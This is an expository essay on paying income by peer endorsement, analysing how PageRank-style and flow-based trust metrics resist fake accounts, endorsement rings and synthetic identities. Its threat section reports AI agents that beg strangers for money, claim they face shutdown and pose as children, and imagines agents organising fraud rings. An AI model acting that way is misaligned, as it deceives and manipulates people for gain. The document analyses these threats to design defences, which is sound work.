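# Allocating income and influence by peer endorsement when AI agents can mass-produce endorsements

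## Sharing out money by who endorses whom

HumaneRank is a proposal to pay people an income based on who endorses them. Each month, every participant endorses other people. A score modelled on PageRank, the formula behind Google's original ranking of web pages, then determines each person's payment. Endorsements from well-endorsed people count for more, and people without endorsements receive a basic income. Schemes of this kind use an endorsement graph, in which points represent accounts and weighted arrows represent endorsements. A trust metric is a rule that turns such a graph into scores or a list of accepted accounts.

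One argument for HumaneRank is that it should resist cheating because it needs human participation. Whether it does depends on how hard it is to imitate that participation. When a person had to open each account, write its messages and keep it active, a convincing fake took hours of work. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own, can now do most of that work at almost no cost. In *Modeling trust on the AI-slop web*, the machine learning engineer van Stegeren (2026) writes, "Putting text on the internet is no longer proof-of-work." She responds by revisiting vouching, particularly the web of trust, an older arrangement in which people sign each other's cryptographic keys to confirm who owns them. Machine-made text has therefore revived interest in endorsement graphs while also making endorsements easy to forge.

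### Earlier versions

*Eigenmorality*, a June 2014 blog post by the computer scientist Aaronson, starts by defining a moral person as someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Linear algebra removes the apparent circularity. Everyone starts with the same number of credits and gains more by cooperating with others, with larger gains when the partner already has many credits. The calculation is repeated until the numbers settle. The resulting list is an eigenvector of the table of who cooperates with whom, hence the name. A student, Tyler Singer-Clark, tried the measure on simple programs playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players meet repeatedly and each time either cooperate or cheat. The scores agreed fairly well with intuition.

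In the same post, Aaronson applied the method to political influence and called the result eigendemocracy. People would declare whom they trust on each subject, and the views of people trusted by other trusted people would carry extra weight, perhaps even the force of law once a large enough connected group agreed. Two days later he added a problem raised by a commenter, which he now considered the biggest. Google could learn something from links because people had reasons for linking other than raising a page's rank. If a trust network existed only to settle political decisions, people could pick the outcome they wanted and then declare trust in whichever experts favoured it. He concluded that eigendemocracy could improve on ordinary voting only if the network also served some other purpose, and he admitted that he had no very good answer for how to get people to reveal whom they really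 trust.

This objection seems more serious for HumaneRank than for eigendemocracy. Someone who misreports an endorsement in an income scheme can get cash for it, while a voter who misreports trust gets a slightly better chance of a policy that everyone then lives under.

Another commenter on the post foresaw the automated version. Programmers would launch endless bot-written websites that cite each other, and a PageRank-type formula would rank this fake internet above the smaller human one unless people decided beforehand which sites deserve authority. The commenter was asking for what the later literature calls seeds, which are accounts chosen in advance as trustworthy, from which score starts to flow.

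The most developed early proposal concerns research grants. *Collective allocation of science funding* (Bollen, Crandall and colleagues, 2013) proposes replacing much of grant review with an equal yearly grant to every qualified scientist. Each scientist would have to pass a fixed fraction *F* of everything they received, including the base grant, to other scientists. In the paper's example, the base grant is $100,000 and *F* is one half. A scientist who receives another $200,000 from colleagues can spend $150,000 on her own research and must give away the other $150,000. Scientists would not write applications for this money, and would spend only a few minutes a year choosing recipients on a website.

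Bollen and colleagues simulated 867,872 scientists giving money to others in proportion to how often they had cited them over the previous five years. The payments were heavy-tailed, with a few people receiving a great deal, much like actual funding from the two main American science agencies. The match was much looser for individuals. Across the 65,610 scientists whose names appeared in both sets of records, simulated and actual funding had a correlation of about 0.27, so one accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in the other. Crude name matching probably explains some of the gap, and nobody knows that the actual grants went to the right people. The larger limitation, which Aaronson's commenter identified, is that the scientists chose their citations when no grant money depended on them, so the simulation cannot show how they would behave if each citation moved thousands of dollars.

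To prevent collusion, the proposal suggests barring donations to advisors, advisees, close collaborators and colleagues at the same institution, and keeping donations confidential. Unlike HumaneRank, it has the funding agency draw up the list of qualified scientists from academic appointments or recent publications, so nobody can join by opening an account. *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science* (2019) compared the scheme, by then called Self-Organized Fund Allocation, with the current system. In 2016 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the country's main research funder to set up a pilot.

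EigenKarma, a volunteer-built prototype announced in early 2023, applied the same mathematics to upvotes on forums and chat servers. It gave each user a personal trust graph instead of computing a global score. Upvoting someone added a little trust in that person and a smaller amount in the people they trusted. Even a million upvotes would not raise a writer's standing with a reader who trusted none of the upvoters. The developers expected AI-run accounts to flood online forums and offered the design partly as a defence. A few communities tested it, but the project is now largely abandoned, so there is little evidence of whether the design works.

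*Respect*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, is the proposal closest to HumaneRank. It offers a PageRank-like score as an alternative to universal basic income. Everyone starts with ten points and rates others from 0 to 10, and companies with scarce goods give them first to the people with the highest scores. To prevent fraud, it relies on algorithms that look for cheaters in the pattern of social connections and "ensure everyone only has one account". If such algorithms worked that well, a large part of the problem would disappear. A few projects, including SourceCred, have actually paid people by their place in a graph.

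### From endorsements to payments

PageRank gives each account a score made of two parts: a share that arrives regardless of endorsements, and whatever the account's endorsers pass on. Written directly in money, the formula is

$$p_i = (1-d)\,\bar{p} + d \sum_j w_{ji}\, p_j$$

Here *p* with the subscript *i* is the payment to person *i*, and *p* with a bar is the average payment. The weight *w* is the fraction of person *j*'s endorsements that goes to person *i*, so each person's weights add up to 1. The damping factor *d*, usually 0.85, is the fraction of each score that is passed on through endorsements. The rest is the restart share, which this version of the system divides equally among everyone each round.

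Take four people and an average payment of $1,000, so that there is $4,000 to divide. Ada endorses Ben and Cleo equally. Ben endorses Cleo, Cleo endorses Ada, and Dan endorses Cleo. Nobody endorses Dan. Everyone gets a restart share of $150, and the rest follows the arrows:

- Dan = 150
- Ben = 150 + 0.425 × Ada
- Cleo = 150 + 0.425 × Ada + 0.85 × Ben + 0.85 × Dan
- Ada = 150 + 0.85 × Cleo

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives Cleo = 405 + 0.786 × Ada. Substituting that into the last gives Ada = 494.25 + 0.668 × Ada, so Ada receives $1,490, which determines the other payments. For a million accounts, a computer would instead start everyone at the average and apply the formula repeatedly until the payments stop changing.

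| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,084 | $1,490 |
| Ben | $1,000 | $575 | $575 | $783 |
| Cleo | $1,000 | $2,275 | $1,191 | $1,577 |
| Dan | $1,000 | $150 | $150 | $150 |

Ada has one endorser and Cleo has three, yet Ada earns nearly as much because her endorser is Cleo. Cleo's endorsement adds $1,340 a month to Ada's payment, while Dan's adds $127.50 to Cleo's. The 85% determines how much an endorsement adds to the recipient's payment, and nothing is deducted from the endorser's.

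Now suppose Ada drops Ben and endorses only Cleo. Nobody else changes anything, and the quality of everyone's work stays the same. Ada's payment rises from $1,490 to $1,781 because all the score she passes on now goes to Cleo, who sends it back to her. Ben's payment falls from $783 to $150. Ada gains $291 a month by being less honest about Ben, without using a fake account or an accomplice.

The grant scheme of Bollen and colleagues has the same structure, as they point out. If scientists' giving habits stay the same, the amount each keeps to spend satisfies the PageRank formula exactly, with *F* in place of *d* and the base grant as the average payment. A scientist who receives no donations therefore keeps $50,000 of her $100,000. In the simulation, a low *F* brought payments close to equality and a high *F* concentrated them.

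The running example is a scheme with 1 million people, an average payment of $1,000 a month and *d* = 0.85. The scheme pays out $1 billion a month, with $150 million divided into equal restart shares and $850 million distributed according to endorsements. A person whom nobody endorses gets $150 a month, assuming that everyone endorses at least one other person. The usual convention treats someone who endorses nobody as endorsing everybody equally, which would raise the $150 a little. Someone who receives the average payment and endorses ten people equally adds $85 a month to each person's payment.

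The restart share thus serves the same purpose as HumaneRank's basic income, though $150 is meagre. Lowering *d* to 0.5 would raise it to $500, but every account would receive that amount, whoever or whatever controls it. Alternatively, the system could pay the restart share only to seeds. Unendorsed fake accounts would then get nothing, but unendorsed people would get nothing either, and the basic income would have to come from another source, with its own check on who may claim it.

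### Income and influence

The same scores could also distribute *influence*, which here means votes, reach (how many people see what someone writes) and admission (whether a group lets someone in). Eigendemocracy concerns votes, while EigenKarma mostly concerned reach. Admission is a current question for open-source programmers, who according to van Stegeren face a "firehose" of AI-made code contributions. One of them, Samuel Colvin, has proposed a shared reputation system to help decide which contributors deserve attention. In the grant scheme, a scientist who receives more money also gains influence, because they have more to give away.

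A defence that works for a search engine or forum may fail for an income scheme. A search engine or forum can give strangers no weight until someone vouches for them. This is hard on newcomers, but they can usually tolerate it. A scheme that includes a basic income has to pay strangers, and a new fake account looks exactly like an unendorsed stranger.

Reach can also differ between readers, as it did in EigenKarma, so a fake account can fool one group of readers without affecting another. But a payment is a single number, so someone has to decide whose trust counts in computing it.

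Fraud also does different damage when it takes money than when it takes votes. If it takes 2% of the budget in the running example, honest people lose on average $20 of their $1,000, which might be tolerable for a welfare system. Taking 2% of the votes may change nothing or may reverse a close decision. But a forum that discovers fake votes can recount without them, while most of the money that has left the system can't be recovered.

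### Three threats

**Fake accounts.** A fake account, or Sybil, is one of many accounts run by a single operator who presents them as separate people. In the running example, 10,000 fake accounts would receive about $1.5 million a month in restart shares without any endorsements. The operator can then have them endorse each other or all endorse the operator. To get more of the money that follows endorsements, the operator needs attack edges, which are endorsements of fake accounts by genuine people.

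AI agents make both the accounts and the persuasion cheaper. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes messages in which AI agents beg for $20, warn that they face shutdown without it, and sometimes pose as children. An endorsement costs the giver nothing, so more people would probably agree to a request for one than to a request for money.

**Rings of real people.** An endorsement ring is a group whose members endorse each other for gain. Identity checks won't catch a ring of real people who each have one genuine account, so these rings are a separate threat from rings of fake accounts. Such a ring could start with a move like Ada's against Ben. AI agents could organise it by finding willing strangers, matching them, and checking each month that everyone has kept the bargain.

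Bollen and colleagues suggest keeping endorsements confidential, which would make that last step harder because members could no longer prove that they had delivered. Confidentiality would not stop a single operator with a thousand accounts, since he needs no proof of what his own accounts endorsed. Confidentiality may also be difficult to maintain. In EigenKarma, a new user who upvoted one person could see more or less whom that person trusted.

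A rule that discounts tight clusters will hit honest groups as well as rings, because friends, colleagues and members of a small religious community also endorse each other heavily, and for good reasons. Aaronson conceded a version of this problem with eigenmorality, and credited Luca Trevisan with the point. The measure could not tell a crime syndicate that the majority hates for its crimes from an ethnic minority that the majority hates for being different.

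**Synthetic identities.** A synthetic identity is an invented person, made of real and false details or AI-generated media, who can pass identity checks. It defeats the obvious defense against ordinary fake accounts, proof of personhood, which requires evidence that a living human with no other account is behind each one. Once verified, the invented person collects the restart share like anyone else, and other participants may trust it more because it passed the check.

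HumaneRank claims that human participation keeps fraud out. This claim is strongest against the first of these threats, and only if the system can identify human participation. It does not hold against rings, because everyone in the ring is human.

### What the evidence has to settle

Several kinds of evidence, on different questions, bear on whether such a scheme could work. Mathematical proofs about trust metrics can set an upper bound on how much an operator can steal with a given number of attack edges, however many accounts he creates. Proofs also cover two desirable properties of a payment rule. A rule is Sybilproof if nobody gains by creating extra accounts, and impartial if what people say about others cannot change their own share. PageRank is not impartial, as Ada's $291 shows. What would an impartial rule have to give up?

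Proofs take the number of attack edges as given. Studies of fake accounts can supply that number, since they measure how often real people accept, befriend or vouch for someone who does not exist. An endorsement from an average person who endorses ten others is worth $85, which could justify a fair amount of effort by an operator on each target.

Web links began as honest recommendations and then became worth money, so the worry about motives can be examined by asking how much information they kept and how much work it took to preserve it. Projects that paid people by their place in a graph raise the same question on a smaller scale, as well as the more practical question of whether participants thought the payments fair enough to carry on. Markets in which AI agents rate each other can show what automated endorsement costs in 2026 and which defences still work against it, though they do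 not allocate anything among humans.

Whether a proof-of-personhood system works depends partly on how much a false identity costs. In the running example, an invented person who passes the check once and goes unnoticed for a year collects $1,800 in restart shares alone. Unless a false identity costs more than that to obtain, counting the risk of punishment, someone will find it worthwhile to make them in bulk. But a check strict enough to raise the cost that high may also turn away real people, including some who have no endorsements and depend on the $150.

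## What is proved about fake accounts in PageRank

Whoever runs a payment scheme receives messages from accounts and has to work out how many people are behind those accounts. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible in a large network unless a central authority certifies identities.

His model favors honest participants by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can block anybody else, and the cryptography works. A participant who meets a new account can test it directly or rely on accounts she has already accepted to vouch for it.

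A direct test has to be a task that an attacker can't easily do for two accounts at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large amount of data. It also has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's resources can pass as 50 accounts. All accounts must be tested at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass the test for one account and then reuse the same computer for the next, without limit. If the test relies on human effort, an operator with AI agents has vastly more resources than an ordinary person.

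Vouching has the same weakness. Suppose participants accept any account that ten accepted accounts vouch for. An attacker who gets ten accounts through the direct test can then have them vouch for as many more as he likes. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest participant can get many accounts accepted. He presents a different account to each separate group of ten, and each group vouches for the account it tested. In a network of a million honest participants, he ends up with 100,000 accounts.

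Douceur, who had the web of trust specifically in mind, concluded that vouching works only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone tests everyone else simultaneously, and each account needs more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers in the whole system. He thought none of these conditions was realistic at scale. His result doesn't cover how much money fake accounts can take once admitted, which depends on the payment rule.

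### What a closed group can collect

Call a group of accounts closed if its members endorse only each other. Its total payment, *P*, has three sources: the restart shares its members receive (*R*), the score that people outside direct at it (*A*), and its own endorsements, all of which come back to it. *A* is each outside endorser's payment multiplied by the fraction of their endorsement that goes to the group. Adding up the PageRank formula over all members gives

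$$P = R + dA + dP, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{R + dA}{1-d}$$

Suppose first that every account gets a restart share. A group of *n* accounts receives *R* = *n*(1 − *d*) times the average payment. If nobody outside endorses the group, *P* is *n* times the average payment, so the group's share of all payments equals its share of all accounts.

In the running example, 1 million fakes joining 1 million people would halve the average payment to $500 and take $500 million a month, half the fund, without any genuine person endorsing them. A smaller group of 10,000 fakes would collect about $1.5 million from restart shares alone, but about $9.9 million if they endorsed each other.

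Now suppose that only seeds or verified people get restart shares. *R* is zero for the fakes, and the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{d}{1-d}\,A$$

With *d* = 0.85, the group collects 5.67 times the score that genuine people direct at it. If one person who receives the average payment of $1,000 a month gives the group a tenth of her endorsement, *A* is $100. Her endorsement directly brings in $85. The fakes pass 85% of that back to each other, which adds $72.25, then 85% of that, which adds $61.41, and so on, until the total approaches $567 a month.

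The number of fakes does not appear in this formula. Two fake accounts that endorse each other collect $567 in total, and a million behind the same endorsement would collect the same amount in total. An operator who wants more money needs more attack edges, or ones from people with higher payments.

Because of the multiplication by 5.67, a small amount of misplaced trust is expensive. The table shows how much of the $1 billion fund closed groups of fake accounts would take if verified people gave them a given fraction of all their endorsements, weighted by the endorsers' payments.

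| Fraction of genuine endorsement going to fakes | Fakes' monthly take, *d* = 0.85 | Fakes' monthly take, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $54 million | $10 million |
| 5% | $221 million | $48 million |
| 10% | $362 million | $91 million |

Lowering *d* helps a great deal, but it also reduces what endorsements are worth to honest people.

Fake accounts can also multiply the income their operator gets from his restart share. Suppose nobody endorses a verified person, so he should receive $150. He opens one unverified account, and the two accounts endorse each other. The pair is a closed group with *R* = $150, so it collects $150 / 0.15 = $1,000, the average payment. A scheme that restricts restart shares to verified people but still pays other accounts for endorsements would therefore let everyone earn the average without doing anything for anybody. The scheme could prevent this by ignoring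 unverified accounts altogether. The operator would then need a second real person, and the two would form an endorsement ring.

### Rules that treat every account alike

PageRank gives half of the fund to 1 million fakes, and no other formula of the same general kind can be Sybilproof either. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved this in 2005 for every symmetric rule. Traupman (2007) explains in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that a rule is symmetric if its scores stay the same when the accounts are relabelled. Such a rule uses the pattern of endorsements and no information about which account is which.

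A copying attack defeats every symmetric rule except trivial ones that give everybody the same score whatever the endorsements. The attacker creates a fake twin of every account in the graph and gives the twins the same endorsements among themselves. The graph now has two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give each twin the same score as its original. The attacker therefore owns an account that ties for first place.

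The problem is worse for an income scheme than the theorem suggests. Cheng and Friedman ask whether any one of an attacker's accounts can do better than he would have done honestly. That suits a search engine, where the attacker wants one page at the top, but someone collecting an income can add up the payments to all his accounts. Any symmetric rule that divides a fixed fund gives the twins exactly half of it, even an equal split, which is Sybilproof in Cheng and Friedman's sense.

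The two ways of measuring the gain can give very different answers. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point to maximum flow, a rule that scores an account by how much trust can flow to it through the graph from a chosen viewpoint. It passes Cheng and Friedman's test, since no fake can outscore the attacker. But each new fake can score about as much as the last one, so their total grows without limit. (Advogato, the subject of the next section, used a different flow rule that caps the number of fakes accepted.)

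Scores computed from a fixed viewpoint escape the copying attack. If score enters the graph only at seeds, none of it reaches the copy, because the attacker can copy a seed's endorsements but can't make the twin a seed. In *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016) summarise Cheng and Friedman's work as showing that all but trivial global rules are open to fake accounts, while personalised rules, which score everyone from one participant's viewpoint, *can* be robust. Whether a particular personalised rule is robust depends on how it handles the closed loops that turned $85 into $567.

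### Counting only the first visit

An account's PageRank score is also the fraction of time that a random walker spends there. The walker starts at an account that receives restart shares. At each step, he follows one of the current account's endorsements with probability *d* and otherwise starts again. When an operator and his fakes endorse each other, the walker moves back and forth between them, which raises the operator's score.

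Traupman measured how much fake accounts raise an attacker's score in a simulated online market that used EigenTrust, a version of PageRank for file-sharing networks in which the random walk starts from trusted accounts. One fake account measurably raised the score, and 50 fakes more than doubled it. The percentage gain was about the same whether or not the attacker was one of the trusted accounts.

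John Hopcroft and Daniel Sheldon proposed a simple remedy in 2007, the hitting-time rule. An account's score is the probability that the walker reaches it at least once before restarting. Later visits don't count, so sending the walker back to an account doesn't raise its score. A person's own endorsements can't affect her score either, because the walker follows them only after reaching her. Under this rule, Ada could not have raised her score by dropping Ben. She could still have raised her *payment* if the scheme divides a fixed fund in proportion to scores, since lowering Ben's score leaves more for everyone else.

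One attack, called restart capture, still works. If the walk can start at any account, it will sometimes start at a fake, which can lead straight to its operator. Hopcroft and Sheldon proved, as Liu and colleagues report, that if fakes receive a fraction *ρ* of all starts, an attacker with score *x* can raise it to at most (1 − *ρ*)*x* + *ρ*. With a million fakes among two million accounts, *ρ* is one half. Even an operator whom no genuine person endorses could then receive 85% of the walks that start at his fakes, or about 42% of all walks.

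Liu and colleagues removed restart capture by starting every walk from the participant who is asking for the scores. They then worked out the best attack under each rule. The attacker in their model can misreport whom he trusts and create fakes, but no genuine participant endorses a fake. Under all four rules he should withdraw his endorsements of other people. The rules differ in what he should do with fakes:

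| Rule | Best use of fakes |
|---|---|
| PageRank | As many as possible, each exchanging endorsements with the attacker |
| Personalised PageRank | One, exchanging endorsements with the attacker |
| Hitting time | As many as possible, each endorsing the attacker |
| Personalised hitting time | None |

They also simulated the attacks on computer-generated trust graphs with 500 genuine participants, each of whom had dealt with 50 others. A single fake account moved an attacker up by roughly 70 places on average under personalised PageRank, but fakes did not improve his rank under personalised hitting time.

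The simulations also measured how well the scores guided honest participants, because a rule can resist manipulation and still be useless. Each honest participant looked at a random 5% of the others and dealt with the one with the highest score. Liu and colleagues recorded how often this went well in graphs of 100 genuine participants, where each attacker had ten fake accounts. When nobody cheated, personalised hitting time did slightly worse than the alternatives. PageRank and ordinary hitting time did a little better in sparse graphs, and a plain average of ratings did best in dense ones. Personalised hitting time did best once more than 4% of participants were attacking in sparse graphs, or 10% in dense ones. If AI agents make attacking easy, the share of attackers in a payment scheme would probably be well above those levels.

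The proof covers only the score of the attacker's main account. That is enough if the scores decide whose posts people see first, but not if they decide income. *MeritRank* (2022) describes a serial attack in which the attacker endorses one fake, which endorses a second, and so on. A walker who reaches the attacker then has an 85% chance of reaching the first fake and a 72% chance of reaching the second. The attacker's own score does not rise, but every fake now has a score too. With ten fakes, the group's total is 5.6 times what the attacker has alone, and with a very long chain it approaches 6.7 times. Personalised PageRank has the same limit, but one fake is enough to reach it. If a scheme pays every account in proportion to its score, using hitting time instead of personalised PageRank only makes the attacker create a few more accounts.

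### How far trust can be passed on

All these rules rely on transitive trust, which means that if Ada trusts Ben and Ben trusts Cleo, Ada should trust Cleo to some extent. A scheme for a million people needs transitive trust because almost all of them are strangers to each other. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, asked how much transitive trust a rule can allow before people can exploit it with fake accounts.

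Seuken and Parkes studied networks, such as those for file sharing, in which users do work for each other and report what they received. They considered rules that treat all accounts alike except the one asking, ignore accounts without any links, and give nobody a reason to lie in their reports. They proved that any such rule can be exploited without limit if it also has the strong form of transitive trust, which means that once a user trusts Ben enough, she will also serve everyone he vouches for, no matter how many. Suppose Ben does ten units of real work for her. He then reports that three accounts have each done ten units for him, and all three ask her for work in return. She can't tell whether they are real users or fakes he has just created. He could have named three thousand accounts without doing any more work for her.

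PageRank divides each person's endorsement among the recipients, so it does not have transitive trust in this strong form. Someone who endorses a thousand fakes gives each a thousandth of their endorsement. This is why the fakes behind one attack edge in the running example can collect at most $567.

A weaker form of transitive trust requires only that Ben can pass his standing on to one other account. Seuken and Parkes constructed a rule that achieves this while limiting losses. It keeps a running balance for Ben, which falls whenever she serves someone on his recommendation, until it is used up. But they proved that any rule with even this weak form and the other properties still leaves some gain from fakes. Removing the gain completely requires giving up one of these properties. They describe a rule that also deducts what Ben's recommended accounts consume from his own score. Fakes then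 gain him nothing, but he has a reason to hide the help he received from honest people.

Credit networks avoid the problem by making people liable for those they vouch for. If Ben vouches for Cleo and she takes more than she gives back, Ben owes the difference, so vouching for his own fake account would only leave him in debt to himself. An income scheme could similarly deduct the value of each endorsement from the endorser's payment. People would probably endorse far fewer strangers if each endorsement cost them $85 a month.

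Stannat and colleagues found a mistake in an earlier version of the theorem from 2011, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. That version assumed that the attack takes no work, although the attacker first has to do some. Stannat and colleagues then proved that the attack is still unlimited if adding a new fake beside the old ones does not reduce the old ones' scores. They also gave conditions under which the attacker's total score stays within a fixed multiple of what he earned honestly. Broadly, fakes placed side by side must share what one would get, and the scores along a chain of fakes must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Rules based on random walks generally satisfy both conditions. Stannat and colleagues note that the same conditions reduce the scores of honest people who happen to stand side by side or far down a chain.

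### Limiting the gain with decay

*MeritRank* starts from the view that an open system can't keep fakes out and should aim to limit what they earn. It was designed for online organisations that pay members from a common treasury according to feedback from other members, which is close to what HumaneRank would do for a whole population. Nasrulin (2025), in *Trustworthy Foundations for Web3*, gives the clearest definition of its goal. The definition compares the total score of an attacker and his fakes with the total they would have if the endorsements among them were deleted. A rule is Sybil-tolerant if the ratio of the first total to the second stays below some constant, however many fakes there are. A constant of 1 would mean that fakes bring no gain.

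The method first scales the endorsements each person gives so that they add up to 1, as PageRank does. It then applies up to three kinds of decay.

Transitivity decay ends the random walk with probability *α* at each step. Since *α* = 1 − *d*, where *d* is the damping factor, raising *α* means lowering *d*. The decay limits both long chains of fake accounts and closed loops.

Connectivity decay penalises accounts that depend on a single intermediary. If the fraction of walks that reach an account through the same intermediary exceeds a threshold, the account's score is multiplied by 1 − *β*. Fake accounts usually sit behind one or two attack edges, so this should catch most of them.

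In each period, epoch decay reduces old scores or old endorsements by a factor that depends on *γ*. It is meant to stop an attacker from earning trust once and benefiting from it for years.

The test data came from the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. The data covered June 2019 to May 2022, divided into weeks, and included 2,057 accounts and 35,853 weighted links derived from posts, replies, likes and votes. Each like had a weight of four, as it did when MakerDAO used SourceCred. Each week, the seed was an artificial account that endorsed the ten highest-scoring members equally. The simulated attacker was one of those ten, chosen at random, and added new fake accounts every week after the first 20 weeks.

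Transitivity decay limited the attacker's gain under all three rules tested, which were personalised PageRank, personalised hitting time and maximum flow. The two random-walk rules held up better than maximum flow. Connectivity decay reduced the gain further, and *MeritRank* recommends the two together. (It reports that the gain disappears at *β* = 0, but under its own formula that value means no decay, so it presumably meant the other end of the scale.)

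The attacker gained least without epoch decay, because discounting old feedback gives more weight to new feedback, and an attacker can supply new fakes every week. This negative result is useful because letting endorsements expire is an obvious safeguard for a payment scheme to adopt.

Most of the tests used *α* = 0.4, which corresponds to *d* = 0.6 in the running example. The operator who wins a tenth of an average person's endorsement would then collect $150 a month instead of $567. Connectivity decay with *β* = 0.5 would halve this to $75 if the endorser is not a seed and no other route leads to the fakes. But it would also halve the income of a genuine newcomer with only that one endorsement, from $60 to $30.

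There are two reasons to be careful with the results. First, the simulated fakes all depended on the attacker's own account. Connectivity decay works well against this arrangement, but it has no effect on a fake endorsed by several unrelated people. Second, *MeritRank* found that connectivity decay harmed honest members less than transitivity decay did, but it measured harm by how far the decayed scores differed from the original ones. Nobody checked whether either set of scores matched what members had contributed.

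### Choosing the seeds

Every rule in this section that limits fake accounts does so by starting from accounts someone has decided to trust. Starting from the highest-scoring members, as in the MakerDAO test, avoids an explicit choice, but an attacker who reaches the top then becomes a source of trust.

Seeds are worth corrupting. In Traupman's simulations, fakes created by a seed had scores nine times higher on average than those created by an ordinary member, and the seed lost only about 5% of their own score. Suppose the running example had 1,000 seeds and treated their restart shares only as score to pass on, not as income. Each seed would have at least $150,000 of score a month. A seed who gave all of it to a closed group of fakes would earn that group $850,000 a month. Appointing 100,000 seeds would reduce the group's income to $8,500 a month, but someone would have to vet 100,000 people.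 If 1% of the seeds were corrupt, the total loss would be $8.5 million a month with either number of seeds.

Honest people who are far from the seeds also lose out. A walker reaches the sixth step with probability *d* to the sixth power, so all the accounts six or more endorsements from the nearest seed can together have at most that fraction of the total score. This is 38% at *d* = 0.85, and less than 5% at *d* = 0.6, the setting that cut the operator's income from $567 to $150. If half of the million people in the running example were that far from the seeds, they would average at most $93 a month, however highly they thought of each other's work.

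## Trust counted as flow from chosen people: Advogato

Under PageRank, fake accounts can multiply a little misplaced trust by passing it back and forth. Another family of trust metrics treats trust as something that accounts use up, so fakes gain nothing by endorsing each other. The idea comes from research on verifying that a cryptographic key belongs to the name attached to it. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) worked out how many people an attacker must compromise before others accept a false match between a name and a key.

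### The best any metric can do

The answer depends on the kind of attack. In a node attack, the attacker steals someone's secret key and can then sign any statement in their name. In an edge attack, the attacker only tricks someone into declaring that a key he controls is trustworthy, which is the same as winning an attack edge in an endorsement graph. AI agents could help with either attack, but an edge attack requires only persuasion.

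Suppose ten people vouch for every key. An attacker picks a key that nearly everyone accepts and steals the keys of the ten people who vouch for it. He then blocks their endorsements of the genuine key and uses the stolen keys to endorse his forgery instead. The graph keeps its shape, with the forgery in the genuine key's place, so ten stolen keys are enough to make any metric that depends only on that shape accept the forgery.

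An edge attack takes more people, because each person tricked vouches only for another key as a reliable voucher, not for the forgery itself. The attacker must create stand-ins for all ten vouchers, and each stand-in needs the ten endorsements that the real voucher had. That could mean tricking 100 people, or fewer if some of them vouch for several of the ten. Levien and Aiken give 50 as a realistic figure.

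Maximum flow reaches both limits. Trust starts at the person checking a key and flows along endorsements, and no account can pass on more than its capacity. She accepts the key if one full unit of trust can reach it. If most accounts have a capacity of one tenth, a genuine key with ten endorsements gets the full unit. Trust can reach a forged key only through people whose keys the attacker has stolen, so nine stolen keys give it at most nine tenths of a unit, however many fake keys he creates.

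To resist edge attacks as well, the metric gives each of the target's direct vouchers a capacity of a tenth and each account further back only a fiftieth, so an attacker has to trick 50 people. Accounts next to the person checking get more capacity, because she may trust fewer than ten people directly. An attacker who compromises them can fool her, but hardly anyone else.

| Metric, with ten vouchers per key | Stolen keys needed | Tricked people needed |
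|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain of endorsements | 1 | 1 |
| Number of chains with no member in common | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum flow, tuned against edge attacks | 10 | 50 |
| Best possible | 10 | 50 |

All of this depends on each person having many others vouch for them. In the key database of PGP, an encryption program with its own web of trust, about 35% of the keys in the well-connected part had only one other key vouching for them. A trust metric must either reject those keys or accept a forgery once an attacker steals the one key that vouches. An income scheme that admits newcomers on a single endorsement has the same problem.

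### Sharing one flow among everybody

The 1998 metric evaluates each key separately, so it can count the same flow again for the next key. An attacker who has tricked enough people to get one forgery accepted can therefore get thousands accepted. Twigg and Dimmock, in *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models*, note that maximum flow is optimal against a single forgery but that nobody had shown it to be optimal against many.

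Levien's draft thesis *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004) describes a metric that evaluates all accounts at once and makes them compete for a limited flow. A new endorsement can therefore displace an account that the metric previously accepted, but it never reduces the total number accepted.

Levien had already put this metric to work on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that he launched in November 1999. Users certified each other as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. All trust started from four seeds written into the software, who appear in C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric* as raph (Levien himself), miguel, federico and alan. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, sets out the calculation:

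1. Give each account a capacity that depends on how many endorsements separate it from the seed. Advogato used 800 for the seed, 200 for the next two steps, 50 for the third, and so on.
2. Split each account into an entrance and an exit. One unit of flow can go from the entrance to a sink, a drain that all accounts share. The rest of the capacity leads from the entrance to the exit, so an account with a capacity of 9 can send 1 unit to the sink and pass on 8.
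3. Connect the exit of each endorser to the entrance of everyone they endorse, with no limit on the flow between them.
4. Send as much flow as possible from the seed to the sink, always adding it along the shortest route that still has room.
5. Accept every account that sends its unit to the sink.

Because the calculation fills the shortest routes first, nobody can pass on flow without also being accepted.

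Here is a small example with one seed, Ada. An operator has tricked Cleo into endorsing a fake account, which endorses 999 others.

| Account | Steps from Ada | Capacity | Endorses | Flow received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 9 | Ben, Cleo | 9 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | Dan, Edie | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 4 | Gus, first fake | 4 |
| Dan | 2 | 2 | Fay | 2 |
| Edie | 2 | 2 | nobody | 1 |
| Gus | 2 | 2 | nobody | 1 |
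| First fake | 2 | 2 | 999 other fakes | 2 |
| Fay | 3 | 1 | nobody | 1 |
| 999 other fakes | 3 | 1 each | each other | 1 in total |

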